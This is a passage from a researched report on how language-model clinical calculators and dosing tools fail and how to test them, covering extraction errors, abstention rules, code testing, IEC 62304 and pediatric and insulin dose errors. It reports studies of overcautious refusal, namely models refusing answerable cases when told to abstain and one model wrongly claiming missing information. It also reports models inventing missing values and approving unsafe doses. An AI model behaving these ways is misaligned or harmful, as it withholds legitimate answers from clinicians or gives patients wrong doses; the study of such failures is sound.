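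Unit errors are less common, making up 75 of the 936 errors in the single-calculator cases of *MedCalc-Pro*. Missed negations change very little of the text, but *CuraView* (2026), which classifies errors in clinical documents, notes that they can fundamentally alter a risk assessment.

Treating a finding that the note does not mention as absent or normal is different because developers often do it on purpose, as in MedCalc-Bench. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this convention on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, using six calculators and leaving out about 30% of the inputs. It put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. When the system kept "unknown" separate from "absent" and asked a simulated clinician about the missing findings that mattered, the figure was 0.1%. The 8.5% would be lower in an ordinary mix of patients, because Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that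 in half of them the note did not determine the risk category.

Invented values seem to be rare when the model only has to copy what is there. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini models and fixed rules to turn 300,720 real discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors then checked 13,744 of the model-extracted items and found 231 omissions (1.7%), 157 items with a wrong attribute (1.1%), 42 altered items (0.3%) and 14 invented ones (0.1%). The project left out laboratory values, partly because the summaries had their dates removed, so it gives no rate for the creatinine error. It is still dangerous for a system to read a missing item as "no", because an omission, the most common error here, then becomes a false negative without any warning.

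A model is more likely to invent a value when the real one is missing. In one run of the Tokyo study, the antibiotic data were unavailable, and the model reported two antibiotics taken from the examples in its instructions.

Better formulas and arithmetic do little to help a model extract the right values from the record. When Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the right formula and a code tool, arithmetic errors fell by 83% and formula errors by 78%, but extraction errors fell by only 21%.

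### How small errors compound

A single wrong input can spoil a result, so accuracy per input makes a system look better than it is. The extractor of Zhong and colleagues matched the reference value for 97.47% of inputs. Their 55 calculators need 328 inputs in total, or about six each. If every input is equally likely to be wrong and the errors are independent, the share of cases with all six inputs right is

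0.9747⁶ ≈ 0.857, or about 86%.

The system's final accuracy was 86.73%, but the close match is a coincidence. The wrong answers include 66 cases in which every input was right. If input errors were independent, about 157 of the 1,100 cases would contain at least one, but only 80 of the wrong answers did. Some input errors must have left the answer within the accepted range, or some notes must have contained several errors, or both.

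Schwethelm and colleagues' data allow a more direct check. For past medical history, 95.2% of items were right, and 72.8% of summaries had every item right. Each review covered about 12.5 items, so if errors were independent, about 54% of summaries would have had every item right. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, and short histories are easier to get completely right. The 86% estimate is therefore likely to be somewhat pessimistic as an average.

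It is too optimistic for long scores. At the same rate per input, and again assuming independence, all inputs would be right in 95% of cases for a calculator with two inputs and 68% for one with 15. Accuracy in *MedCalc-Pro* also fell as the number of inputs rose, from 68.9% for calculators with up to three inputs to 54.0% for those with four to seven and 42.8% for those with eight or more. To get all six inputs right in 99% of cases, an extractor would need to get each input right 99.83% of the time, or make about one error in 600 inputs.

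### When a calculator should refuse

A calculator should abstain when it does not fit the patient. For example, one benchmark question applied a high-glucose correction to a woman with low blood sugar. The calculator should also abstain or ask when a missing input could change the decision; otherwise, refusing because of the missing input only causes delay.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, state this rule exactly for scores with a decision threshold T. Let S_min be the lowest total that the missing items allow and S_max the highest:

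- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the threshold whatever the missing items are.
- If S_max < T, the patient does not meet it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the record does not settle the question.

CHADS2, an older stroke score, has a threshold of 2. The 78-year-old gets 1 point for her age. If her record also documents high blood pressure, she has 2 points and meets the threshold regardless of the missing items. If the record rules out high blood pressure, heart failure and diabetes but does not mention an earlier stroke, which is worth 2 points, her total is either 1 or 3, so the system has to prompt for her stroke history.

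Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on 94 short cases, limiting each model to the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. When the record did not settle the question and the prompt asked only for a verdict, they recognized this in 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. In a version that asked for reasoning, 102 of the 125 wrong answers (81.6%) came from models filling in a plausible value for the missing item.

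Telling the models to abstain when unsure and asking for reasoning helped on the unsettled cases but hurt on cases with gaps that did not matter. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 64% to 86% on the former and fell from 81% to 62% on the latter. Across models and prompts, better results on one kind of case tended to accompany worse results on the other. A general instruction to be careful seems to make a model refuse more often without making it better at choosing which cases to refuse.

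Newer models may have less of this problem. In Vera Zúñiga's test, where Claude Opus 5.5 could question a simulated clinician, it answered too early in 0.2% of cases. The rate rose to 2.7% when the clinician sometimes gave a wrong answer or none.

In Vera Zúñiga's own design, a model marks each input as present, absent or unknown. Fixed code then works out every result that is still possible and asks only about inputs that could change the category. With Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the notes, this design reached 99.4% accuracy with 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every gap was equally accurate but required 1.78 questions per case, about half of which could not have changed the category.

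This approach also handles the man whose atorvastatin suggested high cholesterol. If the code treats high cholesterol as unknown, his HEART Score is 4 or 5. Both are moderate risk, so the code doesn't need to ask about it. The 78-year-old's missing weight does matter. With a creatinine of 1.2, her clearance exceeds 50 only if she weighs more than about 82 kg, so the code can ask whether she does, and her doctor can probably answer at a glance.

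Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of this because it counts every refusal as a mistake. With the unreliable clinician, the system that treated missing findings as normal scored 88.0%, and the one that tracked unknowns scored 87.0%. But with unresolved cases assigned to the highest risk still possible, the first system put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the second.

A better test pairs complete records with copies that have had the necessary evidence removed. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) defines separate measures for the two sets. The false-abstention rate is the share of complete records on which the system refuses to answer. Abstention recall is the share of incomplete records on which it refuses. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of incomplete records that get a different answer from the one for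 the original record. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 complete records and 10 of 100 incomplete ones, and 6 of those 10 answers differ from the originals. Its false-abstention rate is 5%, its abstention recall is 90% and its unsafe-answer rate is 6%. For a clinical calculator, the other four answers should arguably count as unsafe too, since the incomplete records lacked the evidence to support them.

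Refusing too often can delay treatment and lead to unnecessary tests, as Watanabe and colleagues point out. When the unreliable clinician left a question open and the system assumed the highest possible risk, it put roughly 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category. The system could also need to ask often. Vera Zúñiga found that only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle the risk category, and only 13% did for the HEART Score. A hospital record holds more than a case report, so the share with enough information may be higher there.

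### What to record for each input

To make these errors visible, a calculation trace needs to include a quotation from the record for every input, the date and unit of the value, and a flag that marks the finding as present, absent or unknown.

A program can check the quotation. When a value's quotation did not appear word for word in the note, Vera Zúñiga's code rejected the value and set the input to "unknown". This blocks values with no basis in the text, but not every misreading. "History of diabetes" appears word for word in "no history of diabetes", so the quotation should be the whole sentence. An accurate quotation can also be out of date, such as "creatinine 0.8" from last year's admission.

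Only checking the date would catch that last error. The specification should set a maximum age for each input, and fixed code should enforce it. If the woman's record held only last year's creatinine, the system could show the doctor that value but should request a new test instead of calculating a dose.

The model should copy the unit as it appears in the record and leave the conversion to code, which can also reject impossible values. If the record lists a weight of 132 with no unit, the system should prompt the user for the unit, since both 132 pounds and 132 kg are possible.

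Some evidence suggests that checks of this kind work. The system in *MedCalc-Pro* checks that each input is present, has the right type and unit, and is a permitted option, then compares it with the note. Without these steps, the share of correct inputs fell from 88.5% to 68.8% and the share of correct final scores from 75.8% to 64.5%, though the test covered only 62 nested cases.

An input flagged as unknown must stay flagged until it reaches the calculator's code, because a later step that turns "unknown" into "no" would undo the other checks. The flag also limits the damage from omissions. In Vera Zúñiga's test, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B missed 17% of the findings explicitly ruled out in the notes, but it marked them as unknown, so the system prompted for the ones that mattered and still chose the right category in 99.8% of cases.

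## Applying the formula: model memory, supplied rules and tested code

A system that reads every input correctly still has to apply the right formula and do the arithmetic. It can recall the formula, read it from a specification, or pass the inputs to fixed code. Experiments that changed one of these elements at a time suggest that supplying the formula helps most, and that code then removes most of the remaining arithmetic errors. They also show that model-written code can run without an error message and still be wrong.

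### Supplying the formula

Krohn-Grimberghe tested open-book prompting on GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, using all 1,100 cases of MedCalc-Bench Verified. With only the note and the question, the model got 571 cases right (51.9%). Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised this to 896 (81.5%), and also adding a list of steps to follow raised it by only six more. On a sample of 275 cases, the newer GLM-4.7 went from 36.0% to 85.5% with the specification, but got four fewer cases right when the list of steps was added.

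The newer model's much lower starting score is odd. Both models could run Python, though neither was told to, and they ran in different software. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used Python unasked on some cases, which would make 51.9% too high for the unaided model. The newer model's 36.0% may be the better baseline, since it is close to the best result without tools on the Stanford leaderboard (34.8%). But the models could also use Python in the open-book runs, so none of these scores measures a model's arithmetic alone.

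The specifications came from the benchmark's own code, so they included the formula versions and scoring conventions behind the answer key. Some of the gain must come from the model no longer having to guess these. A hospital would get this part of the gain too, since it would also choose the formula version and supply it to the model.

Krohn-Grimberghe then estimated how high an open-book score could go. With the longest prompt, GLM-4.6V got 902 cases right and 198 wrong. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model with search and tools, attempted only the 198 and solved 140. Adding 902 and 140 gives 1,042 of 1,100, or 94.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe blamed 19 of the remaining cases on the answer key or the grading, and another 10 were too ambiguous to decide. Counting those 29 as correct gives a more optimistic figure of 97.4%.

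Both figures combine results from more than one model. They assume that GPT-5.2 would have solved all 902 cases it was not given, which is plausible but untested. If it had failed on 2% of them, the 94.7% figure would drop to 93.1%.

Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the test's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to extraction. The 30-point estimate has direct support, but the split between arithmetic and extraction is closer to a guess, because GPT-5.2 probably reads notes better than GLM-4.6V as well as calculating better. In Zhong and colleagues' system, which does all arithmetic in code, 7% of cases had both an extraction error and a wrong answer.

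### What a code tool adds

A code tool does little to help a model that doesn't know the formula. Wang and colleagues built a system called MedRaC, which looks up the formula in a library and runs a short Python program that the model writes. They also tested the lookup and the code separately, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B on their 940 cleaned cases. They counted the errors of each type, and one answer could contain several errors.

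| Aids | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 426 | 301 |
| Code only | 776 | 91 | 416 |
| Formula only | 211 | 318 | 213 |
| Formula and code | 170 | 74 | 237 |

With code alone, arithmetic errors fell by almost four-fifths, but the model kept using the wrong formulas. MedRaC got 64.7% of cases right with both code and formula lookup, 53.1% without code and 25.6% without the lookup. Current models remember more formulas than Llama 3.1 8B did, so the lookup probably matters less now.

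When Wang and colleagues enlarged the library from 55 formulas to 785, the lookup always placed the right formula among its top two matches. However, their questions name the calculator, and the same system did badly in *MedCalc-Pro* when a request described only a goal.

For point scores, a worked example sometimes helped more than the formula and code. GPT-4o scored 62.2% on these calculators with one worked example in the prompt and 51.0% with MedRaC. Wang and colleagues think the example shows a model how to turn a note's wording into points, which a scoring table alone does not. A specification for the HEART Score should therefore define terms such as "slightly suspicious" and include one or two worked examples.

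Goodell and colleagues (2025) compared giving language models ready-made calculators for specific tasks with giving them formula lookup or a general code tool. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the calculators helped most. They cut the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% in systems based on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% in those based on GPT.

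### When a model writes the calculator

Each calculator needs its own fixed code, and a hospital may want hundreds of calculators. In Zhong and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 writes the code once per calculator from a rule found online. If the function fails on any of eight past cases, GPT-5.5 repairs it using the expected and actual outputs. Building all 55 calculators took 147 model calls. The finished system, in which the small model Qwen3-8B reads the notes, takes about 2.6 seconds per patient.

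To separate bad code from bad extraction, Zhong and colleagues also ran each set of functions on the benchmark's own inputs.

| How the model wrote the code | Right with the benchmark's inputs | Right from the patient's note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from memory | 74.45% | 73.27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with lookup and repair | 84.45% | 76.18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with lookup and repair | 89.00% | 82.82% |
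| GPT-5.5, with lookup and repair | 94.91% | 86.73% |

The first row is the most worrying because the functions that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory never crashed, yet about a quarter of their results were wrong by the benchmark's standard. A developer who relied on crashes to reveal faulty code would have missed all of these errors.

Lookup and repair together raised the final score by 13.5 points. The experiment does not measure their effects separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better rules and how much from adjusting the code to the benchmark's rounding and answer formats.

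The score also depends on how well the model extracts data from the notes. It fell to 79.18% without the structured form and worked examples, and to 83.73% without special training for the extraction model. When the same trained model had to produce the answer itself, without code, it scored 69.46%. These differences suggest that even a small model can read notes adequately if it has a well-designed form to fill in and no arithmetic to do.

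*AgentMD* describes a language-model system that wrote more than 2,000 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a checked sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their unit tests, which are small tests of single functions. That is impressive for automatic work but would be poor for software in clinical use, where a single failed test should block a release.

### Testing calculator code

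Zhong and colleagues warn that eight random checks may not cover every branch or boundary in the code. A branch is a part of the program that runs only for certain patients, such as those on a particular drug. If a branch applies to one patient in 20, the chance that eight random patients all miss it is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Testers would need 59 random patients for a 95% chance of including at least one to whom the branch applies. A tester who reads the code can instead choose one case that runs the branch.

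The function that mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone was tested on eight cases. Presumably none of them involved hydrocortisone, since the comparison would have exposed the error. The repair rounds couldn't help, because they reused the same cases. Zhong and colleagues chose the extraction model's worked examples so that together they covered all 328 input fields. It would have been better to choose the code's test cases the same way.

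Cut-offs need the closest attention. Krohn-Grimberghe found faults in the benchmark's scripts, including one in the Glasgow-Blatchford score for stomach bleeding. At a urea nitrogen of exactly 70 mg/dL, the script gave 4 points instead of 6. A test at 69 or 71 would have passed. Each cut-off therefore needs a test just below it, one exactly on it and one just above.

A 68-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is a convenient test patient for the rivaroxaban dose. In the Cockcroft–Gault formula, 140 − 68 is 72, which cancels the 72 in the denominator, so his clearance in mL/min equals his weight in kilograms.

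| Test patient | Correct result | Fault that the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 50 kg | 50.0 mL/min, 15 mg | The code gives 20 mg at 50 as well as above it |
| Man, 50.4 kg | 50.4 mL/min, 20 mg | The code rounds to 50 before applying the cut-off |
| Man, 50 kg, creatinine entered as 88.4 µmol/L | 50.0 mL/min, 15 mg | Missing or reversed unit conversion |
| Woman, 55 kg | 46.8 mL/min, 15 mg | Missing factor for women, which would give 55.0 and 20 mg |
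| Man, weight missing | No result | The code assumes a weight |

Unit conversions should have their own tests because mistakes are easy to make. The benchmark's script for HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, multiplied by a conversion factor where it should have divided, which makes the converted value wrong by the square of that factor. The simplest check is to enter the same patient's values in each set of units and require the same answer.

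Another method is to compare the code with a second implementation. Bierbrier, Lo and Wu (2014, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Smartphone Medical Calculation Apps*) compared 14 apps with their own spreadsheet. They checked up to 13 calculators in each app using ten test patients, two with extreme values and eight with mid-range ones. Only 17 of the 1,240 results were wrong, but about half the errors meaningfully changed the patient's prognosis.

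Most of the errors occurred because eight of the 14 apps did not cap creatinine properly. The version of the MELD liver score that US transplant services used at the time treats any creatinine above 4 mg/dL as 4. MELD adds 9.57 times the natural logarithm of creatinine, so without the cap a patient with a creatinine of 8 mg/dL gets 6.6 points too many. In one test case, the error raised the predicted mortality from 52.6% to 71.3%.

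A second implementation is useful only if it is independent. Since eight of the 14 apps shared the MELD error, two apps picked at random would both have had it 31% of the time, and comparing them might have missed it. Two programs written by the same language model, or based on the same faulty table, could also share an error that a comparison might miss.

Comparing implementations can also expose mistakes in a reference answer. Standard tables equate 20 mg of hydrocortisone with 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375. The patient in Zhong and colleagues' example took 162.935 mg, which converts to 6.11 mg. The benchmark's answer is 6.029 mg because the ratio was first rounded to 0.037. Krohn-Grimberghe lists intermediate rounding among the faults in the steroid script. The difference is about 1%, so scoring with a 5% tolerance band doesn't reveal it.

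For a short point score, a program can check every possible combination. The HEART Score has five parts with three levels each, or 243 combinations. If the code adds up all 243 correctly, that amounts to a proof for the adding step, though the rules that assign each level still need separate tests. An equation accepts too many inputs for this, so a formal proof has to be based on the code itself. Either kind of proof shows only that the code matches its specification, so neither would catch a wrong conversion factor for fentanyl in the specification.

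### Formula versions

Bug-free code can still compute an outdated formula. For the 78-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2, the 2009 version of the CKD-EPI kidney equation gives about 43 (without its adjustment for race), and the 2021 version gives about 46. The cutoff between stages 3b and 3a of chronic kidney disease is 45, so the choice of version alone changes her stage.

A model working from memory may use either version, and may switch between runs. Open-book prompting and fixed code both ensure that the right version is used, as long as someone keeps updating the specification. For example, MELD 3.0 lowered the creatinine cap from 4 to 3, so a program that applied the cap correctly in Bierbrier and colleagues' tests would now fail a test of the current score.

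Version control, the standard way of tracking changes to software, makes this manageable. For each change to a calculator, the developer records a new version number, the reason and the date, and reruns every test before release. The calculation trace stores the version number with each result. If someone later finds an error, the hospital can list the patients whose results came from the faulty version.

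Tests have to change with the formula, and an expert has to approve the new expected answers. If someone generates those answers by running the code, the tests will pass even when the code is wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe's audit describes a mistake that such tests would have missed. The script for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation used the women's constant, 0.7, for men instead of 0.9. This lowers the result by 26% for any man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL. Testing one male patient against an independently calculated answer is enough to find the mistake.

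### Two failures of fixed code

Even calculators without a language model have gone wrong on a large scale. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and general practitioners in England used it to decide whom to offer statins. Many ran it inside SystmOne, a patient record system made by TPP. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported that errors in code mapping had made some patients' scores too high and others too low. TPP disabled the calculator while it corrected the fault.

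The QRISK2 formula was correct. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) explains that QRISK2 required diagnoses in the Read 2 coding system, while SystmOne stored them in CTV3. The translation between the two had errors, and the tool had lacked some clinical codes from the start. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

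According to the letter NHS England sent to practices, reproduced in Pulse Today's *In full*, scores since 2009 could be wrong only where the software had filled in the form from the patient's record or had searched records for high-risk patients. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the values got the right score, and so did users of the online version. A tester who checked the calculator by typing in values would therefore have found no fault, which may help explain why the error could last up to seven years.

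The average error seems to have been small. According to the letter, the main danger was that a small change could move a patient across the treatment threshold. Doctors offered statins to patients whose risk was above 10% (20% until 2014). NHS England asked practices to look first at patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

The QRISK2 failure in SystmOne is relevant to language-model calculators because it occurred in transferring facts from the record to the formula, a step that the language model now performs. Tests of the formula alone cannot find such errors, so at least some tests have to start from a realistic record and end at the displayed result.

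In October 2011 Pfizer's UK branch wrote to doctors about calculation errors in its free rheumatology calculator for phones. Pharma Marketing News' *The First Ever “Dear Doctor” Letter Regarding a Mobile Medical App Recall* quotes the letter. The app calculated DAS28, a score for the activity of rheumatoid arthritis, in two ways that use different blood tests. One version came out 15–20% too high on average, and the other 10–15% too low. Scores for psoriasis were up to 50% too low. Pfizer withdrew the app, which many people had downloaded, as the journal article *‘Trust but verify’* also recounts. In December 2011 the Polish regulator, URPL, posted Pfizer's safety notice, *Notatka bezpieczeństwa firmy Pfizer dotycząca aplikacji "Kalkulator reumatologiczny Pfizer*.

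Errors of this size can change treatment. A true DAS28 of 4.5 would have appeared as about 5.3, above the usual cut-off of 5.1 for high disease activity. Testing the app on a few published examples would probably have revealed both faults, because the two kinds of DAS28 normally give similar results for the same patient, but the app made one too high and the other too low.

FDAnews' *FDA Recalls Calculating System* (2011) reports a worse error from the same year, in which the dosage calculator in Draeger's hospital patient-monitoring software could recommend up to ten times the proper dose.

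### The software standard and third-party models

When a calculator counts as medical device software, manufacturers generally follow IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining such software. It dates from 2006, and *Amendment 1* (2015) revised it. The standard does not cover final validation of the device, so following it does not show that a calculator is accurate enough for patients.

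The standard sorts software into three safety classes. According to the software company MathWorks, the class depends on the worst harm a malfunction could cause, after allowing for safeguards outside the software. Software is in class A if a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, in class B if it could lead to a minor injury, and in class C if it could lead to death or serious injury. Higher classes require more design, testing and documentation from the manufacturer.

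When classifying the software, a manufacturer has to assume that it will fail. A calculator that is right 99.9% of the time therefore gets no lower class than one that is right 90% of the time. A rivaroxaban calculator would probably be in class C, because too high a dose can cause fatal bleeding. A safeguard outside the software could lower the class, but only if it would catch the relevant error. A maximum-dose alert in the pharmacy system would miss it, because 20 mg is a normal dose and is too high here only because of this patient's kidney function.

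NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to replace these classes with two levels, one for the current class A and one for B and C together. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, a German committee is discussing how manufacturers could keep distinguishing B from C. The draft would also extend the standard from medical devices to health software generally. The software company Critical Software says the final draft stage began in May 2026 and that the IEC expects to publish the new edition in early to mid 2027. Until then the current edition applies, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes.

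Most companies that build language-model calculators will use a model from another company. IEC 62304 calls this kind of component "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The definition, which the Johner Institute quotes, covers generally available software that wasn't developed for use in the device, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose language model fits the first part. Under the 2015 amendment, a company can't classify a complete medical device software system as SOUP.

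SOUP rules require the device manufacturer to state what the component must do, record its exact version, review the supplier's list of known faults and assess each update. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Mikkonen, 2021) proposed practical ways to apply the SOUP category to machine-learning models.

The SOUP requirements fit language models poorly in places. A conventional supplier can publish a list of bugs, but nobody can list all the notes that a language model will misread. A provider may also replace a hosted model under the same name, so the manufacturer needs a contract or a setting that fixes the version. St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* that the usual SOUP requirements do not cover the risks of such models, and that the AI standards now in preparation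 leave these models out. They also asked 44 people at a device-security conference in October 2025 how to classify a pre-trained model; 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component".

The requirements are much easier to meet in a tool-based design. The manufacturer can specify exactly what the model must return, such as the latest creatinine with its date, unit and source sentence, and test for it. If the model also supplies the formula and does the arithmetic, the manufacturer has to specify and test the model's behavior for every calculator a user might request.

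A function that a model has written in advance, like those of Zhong and colleagues, is probably not SOUP, because the manufacturer had it made for the device. The manufacturer would then have to verify it like the rest of its own code, which is possible for 55 stored functions. It is hard to see how a system that writes a new program for each patient could meet the same requirement, since nobody can review those programs before release.

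## Errors in drug doses

A clinician usually weighs a risk score before acting on it, whereas a nurse may give a prescribed dose within the hour. Dose errors can also be much larger than the ones described so far. Using an old creatinine value raised the 78-year-old woman's rivaroxaban dose from 15 mg to 20 mg, a third too much, but a misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten.

Children are especially vulnerable to dosing errors because many of their doses must be calculated from their weight. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* cites a British review of 81 medication-error incidents between 1993 and 2000, which involved at least 1,144 children. At least 29 of the children died, and a wrong dose was the most common type of error.

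### A tenfold error

England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) traced one such error in detail. HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children* describes Felicity, a four-year-old with a heart condition and a blood clot in her leg. Her doctors agreed on 100 units of dalteparin, an anticoagulant, per kilogram of body weight twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg, so each dose should have been

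15.2 kg × 100 units/kg = 1,520 units, rounded down to 1,500.

The prescriber calculated the correct dose by hand but did not make the manual change that the prescribing software required, so the prescription went through at 15,000 units. Neither the software nor the later checks caught the mistake. Felicity received five of these doses over a weekend, and a scan then showed new bleeding in her brain.

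A test of the arithmetic would not have caught the error. The 15,000-unit dose wasn't obviously absurd either, since it would be right for a 150 kg adult. In a small child, a tenfold overdose may still fit into a single syringe (EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center, *Key Points on Medication Errors*), so the volume may not alert the nurse.

The same prescription could have gone wrong in other ways:

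| Error | Example | Each dose | Compared with 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra zero | 15,000 entered for 1,500 | 15,000 units | 10 times |
| Lost decimal point | Weight entered as 152 kg | 15,200 units | 10 times |
| Pounds read as kilograms | Weight entered as 33.5 kg | 3,350 units | 2.2 times |
| Daily total read as one dose | 3,000 units given twice a day | 3,000 units | 2 times |
| "Per kilogram" left out | 100 units in total | 100 units | One-fifteenth |

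Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold, and mixing up two strengths of a product can cause an error just as large. In 2007, newborn twins in Los Angeles nearly died after staff gave them an adult-strength blood thinner instead of a version a thousand times weaker, according to Relias Media's *Joint Commission warns of pediatric medication errors, urges action*.

### Children's doses and common painkillers

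The most encouraging result for language models comes from a very small test. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine questions to 101 pediatric nurses and three models. One question asks how many milliliters of the painkiller dipyrone to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg/kg from a bottle that holds 1.25 g per 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and the bottle has 250 mg/mL, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Someone who mistakenly converts 1.25 g to 125 mg gets 4 mL, another tenfold overdose.

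In a study by Levin and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and Claude (version 3.0 in parts of the paper and 3.5 in others) answered all nine dose questions correctly, and the nurses averaged 93.1%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got a third wrong. The paper calls its mistakes "reduction errors", which presumably means that the doses were too low. A perfect score on nine questions is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that errs on one question in ten would get all nine right 39% of the time. The questions also supplied every value the model needed, so they did not test whether it could find those values itself.

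GPT-4o scored lower on a harder test. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether four models could find errors of dose or drug choice in 60 prescriptions for children, in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and GPT-4o scored 76.7% in English. All four models were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions.

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, five times each. Two people independently classified the questions using the drug labels and agreed on 222. In 114 questions the proposed dose broke the dosing rules, and the models approved between 14.0% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 60.5% (Mistral-7B) of these. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day, which stays within the general daily maximum of 4,000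 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses but answered only 54.8% of all questions correctly. Most of its mistakes were overcautious, such as answering that a question lacked information when the dose was clearly too high. Open-book prompting, which supplied the label's dosing facts, raised the models' accuracy but could make them overlook missing information. It is therefore not enough on its own to make a model safe with doses, even though it helped greatly with scores.

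### Insulin

People with type 1 diabetes may have to work out insulin doses several times a day. The usual formula for correcting high blood sugar is

correction dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ sensitivity factor − insulin still active

The sensitivity factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose a child has a glucose of 280 mg/dL, a target of 120 and a sensitivity factor of 80. The first part of the formula gives 2 units. If 1 unit from lunch is still active, she needs only 1 more. If she takes 2 more, her predicted glucose is 280 − 3 × 80 = 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

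*Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for insulin still active from earlier doses. In each of 120 prompts, a caregiver reported a child's glucose, between 250 and 400 mg/dL, and asked what to do right away. An answer failed if it recommended an immediate correction dose without an adequate warning about active insulin. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 34.2% of the prompts. On a sample of 50 prompts in the ordinary chat interfaces, Claude failed on 58% and ChatGPT on 98%.

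Failures became very rare when the question mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose. The models could evidently use this information but often didn't prompt users for it. The study used simulated questions and didn't compare the models with clinicians, so it doesn't show how often such advice would cause harm. Some parents would also know from the child's care plan how long to wait between doses.

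Only a few studies compare models with clinicians on insulin. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, entered the records of 60 patients with gestational diabetes into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's starting doses averaged 13.3 units a day more than the clinicians'. The comparison doesn't establish which dose was better, but starting too high risks low blood sugar. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists reviewed 300 treatment recommendations from three small models trained on health records. Of these, 32 (10.7%) were judged potentially risky by at least one endocrinologist.

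### Insulin software with fixed rules

Conventional software also has a poor record on drug doses. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, examined 46 calculators from the app stores. They could obtain the formula for 21, and 18 of those applied it correctly. Of the 46, 31 could show a wrong or inappropriate dose even when the user entered everything correctly.

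Most of the faults were outside the formula. Forty-two apps accepted impossible values in at least some number fields, and 27 calculated a dose with an input missing. Thirteen treated a missing glucose reading as zero. Thirty-five left the user to account for insulin still active from earlier doses, the same omission that Healey and colleagues found in language models.

The apps also followed different national conventions. In American apps, users entered how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the app divided by that number. In most German apps, users entered the inverse, and the app multiplied by it. Someone who needs 1 unit per 10 g and eats 60 g should take 6 units, but entering 10 in an app that multiplies gives 600. Only two of the 46 apps set a maximum dose. Huckvale and colleagues thought such calculators almost certainly met the legal definition of a medical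 device, but none appeared to have completed registration. The study did not measure harm. In a later survey, *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, 29 of 120 people with type 1 diabetes who calculated doses with an app reported wrong results.

A Stanford trial had better results by separating conversation from calculation. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a smart speaker that asked each day about their glucose and insulin, then told them what dose to take. Fixed rules based on published guidelines set the dose, under a protocol, including a maximum dose, that each patient's clinician had approved.

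Within eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients in the speaker group reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. Doses changed an average of 7.3 times in the speaker group and 1.6 times in usual care, so frequent adjustment probably explains most of the benefit. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and milder episodes were about equally common (11 and 10). The trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and with 16 users it can't rule out rare dosing errors. The equivalent design for a language-model calculator would be tool-based calculation.

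### Kidney failure, anticoagulants and opioids

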